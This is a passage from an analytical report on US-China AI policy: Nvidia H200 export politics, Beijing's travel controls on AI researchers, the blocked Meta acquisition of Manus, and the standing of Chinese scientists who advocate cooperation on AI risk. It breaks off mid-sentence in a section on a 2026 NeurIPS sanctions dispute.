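In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200. This was a much better offer because the chip was at least a generation ahead of China's best, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025). Caixin Global's *Nvidia welcomes US nod to sell H200 AI chips in China* (2025) reports that Chinese internet companies still preferred Nvidia's chips for their performance and software, while state bodies used more domestic ones.

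No H200s reached China for months. On 22 April 2026 Lutnick told the Senate that Nvidia had not sold any. He said he understood that Beijing had not allowed the purchases because it wanted to keep the focus on domestic industry, according to GZH's *Lutnick diz que nenhum chip H200 de IA da Nvidia foi vendido* (2026). Lutnick had a motive to say that nothing had shipped, because he was defending the sales policy to sceptical senators. But Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, also said in May that the H200 had earned the company nothing in China, and Nvidia had good reason to want those sales.

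A lack of American licences did not hold up the chips. By May, Washington had approved the sale of 272,000 older AI processors to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to licensing data described by Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Reuters reported early in the year that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had been cleared to buy more than 400,000 H200s. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* repeats this figure without making clear which government cleared the purchases.

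Friendlier relations did not help Nvidia much either. When Trump visited China in May 2026, accompanied by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, Chinese customs added the RTX 5090D V2, a graphics card made for the Chinese market, to a list of banned goods. The Financial Times reported this, citing a document and two people, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*.

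Beijing partly gave way in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be under 200,000 chips. The original report, in the technology publication The Information, cited two unnamed people who said soaring demand for AI processors had helped persuade the authorities. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) had a separate source for the decision. Companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do.

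Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August. Each had a US allowance thought to be as large as 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Many were apparently to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them.

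By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 were in Hong Kong warehouses, according to Reuters' sources as relayed by The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing’s Import Curbs*. The larger number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to Chinese customers that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in late October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The same Reuters sources imply that an eight-chip server cost about $300,000 a year earlier, or $37,500 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 64,000 chips, which fits several deliveries of 10,000 much better than a stockpile of 600,000, unless middlemen own most of the stock or Nvidia has not yet counted it as sold.

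### MOFCOM and the rule of November 2026

The US rule of 16 November, on chips in overseas data centres, grew out of a dispute in Washington. The Irish Times' *Bessent points finger at Lutnick as Nvidia row ignites Washington blame game* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had blamed Lutnick's Commerce Department for failing to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. The department then issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

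The next day, MOFCOM accused Washington of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. It also asked for talks. The MFA used similar language. On the same day, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s and related chips to China and gave no public reason, so the American supply of these chips stopped while Beijing was still rationing them.

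A week later MOFCOM extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. This was a milder step than its statement had suggested. MOFCOM could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, since it would not have had to announce anything new. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that China was being patient because US agencies have "different practices".

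Like Zhou, Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, blamed the rule on American infighting, citing domestic pressure and departmental power struggles, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. If officials in Beijing agree, hardliners get less credit for having predicted American hostility, because the rule would reflect a quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick rather than a settled plan to hold China down. But MOFCOM is the agency most likely to take this view, and the CAC and the NDRC may use the rule differently once they have had more than a few days to respond.

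### An opening for regulators or a standing policy

Beijing may have restricted purchases of Nvidia chips because American hostility gave regulators and domestic chipmakers an opening to limit sales they would otherwise have had to tolerate. Or it may have been following a policy of replacing foreign chips as fast as Chinese factories allowed, whatever Washington did.

| US move | Beijing's next step | Who acted | Evidence |
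|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: licence required for the H20 | Welcomed Nvidia's chief executive | He Lifeng | State media |
| July 2025: H20 released, with Lutnick's remark | Advised companies not to buy it, then summoned Nvidia | CAC, NDRC, MIIT | Unnamed sources for the advice, a public statement for the summons |
| Summer 2025: Nvidia offers the RTX Pro 6000D | Told companies to cancel orders | CAC | Three unnamed sources |
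| December 2025: H200 permitted | Let in none for months, then a limited number | Not disclosed | US testimony, Nvidia's accounts, unnamed sources |
| May 2026: Trump visits China | Banned a graphics card made for China | Customs | A document and two unnamed sources |
| November 2026: controls on overseas data centres | Threatened countermeasures, then extended a pause on its own mineral ban | MOFCOM | Public statements |

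The table is weaker evidence for a standing policy than it first appears. Beijing held companies back mostly when Washington was letting them buy, but this is partly because Beijing could not refuse chips that Washington wouldn't sell. Even a government that resented every US restriction would have had to wait for Washington to relax one before it could turn any chips down.

The September 2025 order and the long H200 delay are more informative because neither followed a reported insult. Trump offered the H200 while trying to steady relations with Xi, and Beijing still held back. Beijing would therefore probably have advised against the H20 eventually, even if Lutnick had kept quiet in July. Resentment over his remark might have lasted until December, but it would have had to last a year to explain the whole record, and Beijing's terms in July 2026 were about computing needs.

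Earlier hostility seems to have mattered more than the remark. During the H20 ban of April 2025, Chinese companies tested more Huawei and Cambricon chips and began to rethink how much they needed Nvidia for inference, according to Fudzilla. Inference means running a trained model, and is less demanding than training. The ban forced companies to learn what domestic chips could do, which made it easier for regulators to insist on them in July.

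Older US measures may also have contributed to the standing policy. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips until late August 2022, when Washington told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell them to China. No Chinese agency is known to have blocked those purchases, but by 2025 three agencies were stopping companies from buying Nvidia chips. The first country-wide US chip controls came in between. Chinese chips also improved over that period, however, and an agency has little reason to ban imports before there is something to replace them with.

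In an opinion piece for Perry World House, Sam Bresnick argues that China knows Washington could restrict its access to advanced chips at any time, and that a temporary pause doesn't change this. If he is right, the two explanations are compatible, because Beijing would have learned from American hostility to expect a cut-off and then kept to a policy that later concessions could not undo.

The CAC's role is weaker evidence that US pressure strengthens the security apparatus. In 2025 the CAC, an internet regulator, used cybersecurity law to influence which chips companies bought, a question that normally belongs to planners and industrial officials. The NDRC and MIIT wanted the same result, so the CAC's apparent gain in influence did not come from overruling them. A year later, officials were asking H200 buyers why they couldn't use a Chinese chip, which is an industrial question. If the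 CAC had believed that Americans could switch off Nvidia's chips remotely, the more powerful H200 should have worried it more than the H20. Beijing still cited cybersecurity as one reason for its slowness over the H200, but this concern did not keep the chips out once developers ran short.

### AI developers against domestic chipmakers

Alibaba and ByteDance had argued for years that without Nvidia's chips, their AI would suffer and China would fall behind the United States. They had some evidence for this from DeepSeek, which reportedly tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, delaying the model, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. Huawei and Cambricon had the opposite interest, since they might lose a sale for every Nvidia chip that customs let in.

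Investors seemed to expect the US rule to hurt China's AI developers and help its chip manufacturers. In November 2026, on the day after the rule, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%, while those of the chip manufacturer SMIC rose by as much as 9%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

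Some Chinese AI developers also make chips. Alibaba designs its own, and in September 2026 its chief executive called the newest of them the most powerful AI chip in China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Baidu makes chips too. A developer with its own chips to sell has less reason to fight a rule that makes everyone buy Chinese chips.

In 2025 the developers did not get their way. They cut or cancelled their orders for two Nvidia chips because of advice that had no legal text behind it, even though MOFCOM and the MFA were friendlier to Nvidia. In 2026 they gained something, but far less than they wanted. Beijing would let them train on some American chips but told them to use Chinese ones for inference. Perry World House reports that it also told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Reuters' sources said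 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were ordering more than three million weaker Nvidia graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Demand on that scale suggests that the developers did not choose most of the shift to Chinese chips.

The shortage of domestic chips probably helped the developers more than lobbying did, because domestic chipmakers could hardly demand the whole market when they could not supply it. Huawei will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which Perry World House estimates at less than 1% of the computing capacity that Huawei's US competitors produce.

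Developers could also rent Nvidia chips abroad, which made Beijing's refusals less harmful. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected overseas data centres to provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China". If Washington enforces it, Beijing will find it harder to keep H200s out without slowing its best AI companies, and developers will have a better argument for importing them, though they may not get the chance to use it. When a journalist asked on 23 November whether Beijing was in talks to buy less advanced American chips, a foreign ministry spokesman only referred back to China's position on export controls, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

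The theory of self-reliance predicted that companies would go back to American chips when the pressure eased. They tried to, but the state stopped most of them. This is good evidence that the self-reliance camp was strong enough by 2025 to overrule some of China's richest companies, but it gives fairly weak support to the idea that any one American act made the camp that strong.

The reporting on these decisions does not mention any advocates of cooperation on AI risk. It describes regulators, chipmakers, developers and trade officials arguing about supply. When the CAC raised *anquan* (safety or security), it was concerned about hardware that a foreign government might track or disable, not models that escape human control. Chinese scientists who want to work with Americans could have gained or lost influence over these nineteen months without affecting any chip orders. MOFCOM and the MFA,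 which usually handle talks with foreigners, lost the argument over the H20, but they had been defending trade rather than cooperation on AI risk.

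## State controls on AI researchers and company sales

Since 2023, Chinese officials have tightened control over the people who build AI, limiting where they travel and to whom they may sell their companies. If US pressure has strengthened the security apparatus, the effect should be easiest to see here, because security services routinely monitor people who know secrets. The controls have grown steadily, but when outsiders can identify the agency responsible, it has usually been an economic one. China also imposed several of the strictest controls while Washington was easing its own restrictions.

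### The spy agency and the Counter-Espionage Law

The clearest legal gain for the MSS, the intelligence service, is the revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect in July 2023. The 2014 version mainly covered state secrets and intelligence. The new version also covers passing on any other documents, data or materials that bear on "national security and interests", which it does not define. The law does not mention AI, but an unpublished training method could plausibly fall under it. The revision also lets the MSS temporarily bar citizens from leaving China if the ministry thinks their departure could endanger national security, even if they have broken no rule.

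Legislators began reviewing the draft in August 2022, before the US imposed its first country-wide chip controls, so those controls did not prompt it. Earlier US measures may have contributed, but the law is one of a series of security statutes that began in 2014, and general tightening under Xi explains it at least as well.

In August 2023 the MSS, which had long avoided publicity, opened a public WeChat account, where some of its posts have been about AI. In 2025 it described a researcher who leaked secrets by uploading core data to an AI app for help with a report. That July it warned that foreign chips and software might contain backdoors, shortly before the CAC summoned Nvidia over the same suspicion. In August it warned that false material could "poison" the data used to train AI models. The MSS would have reason to issue such warnings whatever Washington did, and posting them gives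 it no authority over laboratories.

### Advice against US travel

In late February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Taipei Times (2025), the authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that Washington might have executives detained and use them as bargaining chips. The Journal compared such detentions to that of a Huawei executive whom Canada held at Washington's request during Trump's first term.

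Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang issued the warnings, but there was no formal ban, according to GZERO Media (2025). Executives who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand. When they returned, they had to tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met, according to the Kyabram Free Press, an Australian newspaper that carried the same story.

The fear of detention is the best evidence that American behaviour led to a control on AI researchers. If the Journal's sources were right, officials expected Washington to treat Chinese executives as hostages, and they had a precedent. But that precedent was more than six years old. More recently, in January, Trump had returned to office and DeepSeek had released R1. DeepSeek's success gave Chinese laboratories more to hide, which would have worried officials even if relations with Washington had been good.

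In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key research staff so that they could not leave China without approval. NDTV relayed the story and attributed the restriction to government pressure, but The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed it. DeepSeek's engineers had just become famous, so the company had its own reasons to keep them in China. The state's role is clearer in investment, where provincial officials in Zhejiang were reportedly screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers. The reports do not mention the MSS.

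### From advice to permission

By May 2026, government agencies had told a number of start-up founders, researchers and executives that they must get approval before any trip abroad, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The restrictions affected companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Previously, some private-sector engineers had to report their trips but did not necessarily have to wait for approval.

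China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and the heads of state companies. More recently, it applied similar rules to private firms and chose people by the importance of their work instead of their rank or employer. That requires someone in the government to know who matters inside each laboratory. Bloomberg's sources did not say who that was. Bloomberg asked MIIT for comment and got no reply, but this is little evidence that MIIT runs the system.

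In late September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). An engineer whose family is in China has a strong reason to come back. Bloomberg says the curbs are meant to stop know-how from reaching the United States. It reports that official anxiety has grown since Meta bought Manus, but that the curbs on AI staff are not necessarily linked to that case.

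China also has a new published rule on exit bans, separate from the approval system. Under a regulation of the State Council (2026), in force since 15 September, MOFCOM and other relevant ministries can bar citizens from leaving if they break export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger "industrial security or technological security". The ministries must normally give the person their reasons in writing, but need not if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

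Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, think the change is smaller than it looks. In *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, they write that the rule requires a violation, so officials cannot use it against someone merely because of their job or employer. They add that an earlier law already let ministries stop citizens from leaving if their departure might endanger national security or interests. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, is less reassured. He told AFP, in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), that security offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how Beijing uses the rule only from actual cases.

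The 2026 regulation is the first of these measures to name technological security as a ground for keeping someone in the country. The only ministry it singles out to make that decision is MOFCOM, which handles trade. The MSS already had a broader power and did not need the new one.

### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. Butterfly Effect, a Chinese start-up founded in 2022, developed it. After a funding round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, the company moved its headquarters and core team from Beijing to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Many Chinese companies have gone there to distance themselves from China, according to Fortune. In December Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for about $2 billion, and that the start-up would close its operations in China.

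China's security leadership reportedly reacted first to Meta's $2bn deal for Manus. The Financial Times reported that the Central National Security Commission judged the deal a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. According to OODA Loop's summary of that report, *Inside China’s probe of Meta’s ‘conspiratorial’ $2bn Manus deal*, the commission reached this opinion shortly after the announcement, and several agencies then began to review the sale. This account comes from two people who learned of the opinion later. Some officials worried that harsh measures would frighten the technology industry.

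MOFCOM announced its own assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. The assessment began with export controls and technology transfer. By late January, regulators were also examining currency flows, tax and overseas investment, according to Bloomberg's *China Deepens Review of Meta’s Landmark $2 Billion Manus Buyout* (2026). The wider scope may mean that officials already disliked the sale and were looking for the best law to use against it.

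In March the NDRC summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials asked them whether the company's Chinese entities had broken foreign investment rules, according to three people cited by the Financial Times, whose account appears in OODA Loop's *China reviews $2bn Manus sale to Meta*. The Standard reported that the two men later learned they could not leave China, though they could travel within it. Meta maintained that the transaction was fully compliant. Fortune notes that Beijing routinely bars people from leaving while it investigates them, so the exit ban can be explained without reference to AI or the United States.

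On 27 April the NDRC published a one-sentence notice that the office running China's security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) confirmed the decision. The notice gave no reasons. By then the sale had closed, and Meta had built Manus's technology into some of its own products.

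In June, Manus's early investors, including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent, were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By September, it was operating independently again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It is unclear whether the founders can now leave China.

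### Who decided on Manus

The NDRC made the formal decision. It houses the review office and leads the mechanism with MOFCOM, under measures that took effect in 2021. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* says Beijing had never publicly used this tool before, and could have relied on antitrust or export-control law instead. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at JunHe in Beijing, says the decision was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in Chinese AI.

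The founders faced questions about investment rules from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planner. None of the reporting on the case gives the Ministry of State Security a role. The case therefore added to the NDRC's authority and served the goal of self-reliance. A decision by the ministry would have shown that an intelligence service could cancel a commercial sale, and the founders might have faced questions about espionage.

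The commission's opinion complicates this, because the commission is the top body in the security apparatus. If the Financial Times is right, the commission condemned the sale before the economic agencies had finished, or perhaps even started, their reviews. The NDRC may then have been acting on someone else's conclusion. This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that security bodies influence what happens to AI companies, but it depends on two unnamed people who heard about the opinion second-hand. And since Xi chairs the commission, its opinion could have been his own, in which case no agency had to prevail over another.

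The officials who worried about frightening the technology industry lost the argument, at least on this sale. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, tried to calm the industry's fears by telling AI companies to "go global when ready", according to the South China Morning Post. Two days after Beijing used a security review to cancel Meta's purchase, the account also complained that certain countries used such reviews to target other nations' AI.

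The Manus case began with an attractive commercial offer from Meta, not a US government measure. The offer came in the same month that Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. A more hostile administration might have forbidden the purchase itself, leaving Beijing no need to intervene. American policy may have played a part earlier, however. US rules in force since January 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, which gave Manus, whose lead investor was American, a reason to stop being a Chinese company.

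The decision may also have been a bargaining move. Trump was about to visit China, and the two governments were negotiating over investment, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that a person briefed on the NDRC's thinking told the Financial Times the order was meant to deter similar sales and build leverage before the summit. Leverage alone would be an odd reason to start a review in January, but it could explain the order's harshness and timing.

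### Fear of America, fear of loss and general tightening

| Control | Who acted | US measure shortly before | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Counter-Espionage Law, 2023 | Legislature, at the MSS's benefit | Chip controls, but the draft came first | General tightening |
| Advice against US travel, early 2025 | Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang | AI Diffusion Rule; return of Trump | Fear of leaks and of detention |
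| DeepSeek passports, March 2025 | High-Flyer, perhaps on official orders | Same | Fear of losing staff and secrets |
| Manus review and prohibition, December 2025 to April 2026 | NDRC, reportedly after the National Security Commission | None; Washington was easing chip sales | Fear of losing technology and talent |
| Travel approval for private AI staff, by May 2026 | Unnamed agencies | None known | Fear of losing technology |
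| Exit-ban regulation, July 2026 | State Council, with powers for MOFCOM | Guidance on Chinese firms abroad, May 2026 | General tightening, fear of losing technology |
| Travel approval for families, September 2026 | Unnamed agencies | None known | Fear of losing technology and talent |

Fear of losing technology and talent explains more of the controls in the table than fear of American hostility does. The two fears are related, since Chinese officials would mind less about losing engineers to a friendly country, but different American actions cause them. Chip controls and arrests make the United States look threatening, whereas high salaries and a $2 billion offer make it look tempting. Most of the recent controls are better suited to stopping people from accepting such offers.

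A general tightening of rules on cross-border activity also explains much of the state's control over AI researchers and company sales. The exit regulation covers engineers, but also tourists in dangerous countries, false visa applications and emigration agents. Ten days before the Manus decision, the State Council approved new rules on Chinese investment abroad, which Reed Smith (2026) describes as supervising the whole investment process. Song and Guan see these rules, the exit regulation and a tax notice on offshore trusts as parts of one policy of regulating cross-border activity, and the tax notice has little to do with American chip policy.

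Officials added to these controls after US pressure eased, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. After the trade truce of November 2025 and the H200 decision, they imposed an exit ban on Manus's founders, introduced a permission system for private AI staff and extended that system to families. Officials may have regarded the truce as temporary, and the two governments were still accusing each other of stealing AI capabilities in the months before September 2026. Even so, the controls tracked the rising value of Chinese AI much more closely than they tracked US export policy.

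### Safety researchers and meetings abroad

None of the reports on these controls identifies a safety researcher who missed a meeting abroad because of them. The closest case is Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who declined an invitation to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, the Journal reported. But he is a company head rather than a safety researcher, and he may not have wanted to go. Other Chinese experts did go to Paris and presented CnAISDA at an event alongside the summit.

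The 2026 permission system could still apply to safety researchers. Officials choose people for their importance to advanced AI, and someone who tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities knows a lot about how it works. A law professor who studies AI treaties is a less likely target. But prominent university researchers faced travel restrictions long before 2026, so even a documented refusal to let one travel might have nothing to do with the new rules or the United States.

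Refusals are also unlikely to become public, since a researcher who complained would put his next application at risk. Attendance lists from safety meetings would be more useful, because organisers invite many of the same Chinese scientists every year. If company scientists stopped coming after the spring of 2026 while professors kept coming, the permission system would be the most likely explanation.

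## The scientists who argue for cooperation on AI risk

China's best-known advocates of cooperation on AI risk have gained platforms since the US imposed country-wide chip controls in October 2022, and there is no public sign that any of them has lost a post because of US pressure. Joint work with Americans has suffered more, although it began to decline before those controls. The evidence therefore supports the third part of the claim, that US pressure weakens cooperation on risk, more strongly for joint work than for the advocates' standing.

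### Who they are and whom they can reach

Most of these scientists work at universities or state-backed laboratories, and several are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Xi sent Yao a public letter that year praising his scientific work rather than his warnings.

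Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, is an outside adviser to the State Council. He also chaired a science ministry (MOST) committee whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to remain under human control. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on the same committee. He has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and he directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security.

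Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, was a senior adviser on the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. In 2025 he and Xue helped draft the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities by more than 100 experts, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, is a Beijing organisation that brings together Chinese and foreign safety researchers and does its own research. Zhou Bowen, the director of the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI.

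These scientists have access to the leadership, but mostly as advisers. DeepSeek's founder was invited to meet both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of releasing R1 in January 2025. None of the safety scientists is known to have had a comparable reception for work on risk. Xue and Zeng also had a formal route into government through MOST, so the ministry's losses since 2023 have probably reduced their influence.

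### An invitation and a new association

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a useful test because its origin involved an offer rather than a threat. China attended the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There the British and American governments announced safety institutes to test advanced models and study their dangers. Some Chinese experts wanted one too, and several of them welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024 after the American-based physicist Max Tegmark raised it.

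The government had a more practical reason to act. It did not want to be left out of the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, which the Biden administration was preparing to host that November. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety then began pressing the government to create one.

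Agencies argued through late summer and autumn over which would control China's AI safety institute. Would-be institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and several websites claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a national research network on AI development and safety, but months passed without an official announcement. China was still not a member when the international network of safety institutes began, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes CnAISDA as a bid for a seat. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris.

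The government had chosen an association of existing bodies over a new institute, which Singer and colleagues explain spared it from picking a winner among the rivals. The founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies under MIIT, the industry ministry. One of the two works on industrial development and had done little on AI, so it may be there to argue for growth.

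This history suggests that an offer of inclusion can help the scientists. Some of them had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, but they got a national body only after foreigners made it a condition of entry. This happened even though Washington was tightening its chip controls at the time. An official who wanted to support the scientists could now name something China would gain.

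Sheehan's comparison of two summits supports the same conclusion. Chinese leaders believed that Britain had invited them to Bletchley at the last minute, and they sent a vice minister of science. France invited them to Paris early and at leader level, and they sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier. But the Paris summit focused less on safety and more on industry, which is Zhang's field, so Beijing might have sent him anyway.

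The CnAISDA story has limits as evidence. Sheehan tells it in a footnote, based partly on what people told him. Beijing might have created something similar without the network, since France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025 and the Third Plenum had already called for oversight of AI *anquan* (safety or security). Sheehan also does not say that the foreign contacts were American, so the episode is better evidence about inclusion in general than about concessions from Washington.

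CnAISDA's weak mandate limits the inference further. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. CnAISDA did not test models, though some of its members did. An official from the NDRC, the planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. But this backing commits the government to little, because the association cannot delay the release of a model or spend public money. The scientists gained a platform and a title, though the NDRC, which reportedly oversees the association, may have gained more.

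The American side had also changed by the time CnAISDA appeared. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the director of the US institute resigned soon after Trump took office. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Beijing had built CnAISDA to join a network that Washington was losing interest in. It is now impossible to know whether a seat in the network would have led Beijing to give CnAISDA money and a testing role.

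### The Beijing Academy on the Entity List

On 25 March 2025, about six weeks after the launch in Paris, Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a founding member of CnAISDA, on the Entity List. The academy is a government-backed institute that builds large models, and it was one of the main places where Chinese and foreign safety researchers met. Its conferences in 2023 and 2024 included safety forums with foreign speakers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. It also co-hosted a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of gatherings of mostly Chinese and Western scientists. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) describes promoting cooperation as probably the academy's most important contribution to AI safety and recommends it as a partner for foreign safety institutes.

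Washington gave a military reason for the listing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses the academy and a Beijing technology company of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation. It also says they developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but gives no examples. The Bureau will normally refuse licences to supply the academy.

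The academy called the listing a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*). It argued that its research was public and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). So a Beijing institute could still cite contact with foreign safety researchers in its favour, at least when arguing with Americans.

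Removing a name from the Entity List is harder than adding one, because removal requires a unanimous vote of the US agencies on the responsible committee, while addition requires only a majority. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, the Commerce Department paused export-control actions affecting China, according to Koren and Spicher in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*. Such a pause stops new measures but doesn't remove institutes that are already listed. If a listing discourages joint work, it can therefore continue to do so even as relations between the two governments improve.

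Most of the evidence that the listing discourages joint work consists of predictions. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's dangers. AI Frontiers was "sure" that it would have a chilling effect. The rules do not forbid conversations or shared conference panels, but the boundary between talking and transferring technology is unclear in a technical field such as AI, and US university lawyers have little to gain from testing it.

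Nobody has publicly identified a safety project that ended because of the listing. CnAISDA continued to meet foreigners, and in July 2026 it held a closed-door evening in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including members of British and American conference delegations. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) still lists the academy among the founding members, but the four speakers it names all came from Tsinghua or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Foreigners may have preferred to avoid the academy, or the Tsinghua institutes that co-hosted the evening may simply have chosen their own people.

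In January 2025, two months before it listed the academy, Washington added Zhipu, another participant in international safety work, to the Entity List (Federal Register, 2025). Zhipu, an AI developer now called Z.AI, was the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that signed them at the Seoul summit in May 2024 promised to set thresholds at which a model becomes too risky and to act when a model reaches them. Zhipu's listing did not deter two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, from signing the same commitments in Paris within weeks.

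Nothing suggests that Washington was punishing Zhipu or the academy for their work on safety. Still, a Chinese official who distrusts foreign contacts can now point out that this work protected neither of them. It is not publicly known whether anyone in Beijing has made this argument or won with it.

### A boycott and a decline in joint papers

A dispute over NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, provides better evidence of damage to joint work. On 23 March 2026 its organisers, a foundation in San Diego, published rules that appeared to exclude every institution in a broad US sanctions database, including Huawei and the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Four days later the organisers apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). They had meant to refer only to a list of drug traffickers and terrorist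 groups.

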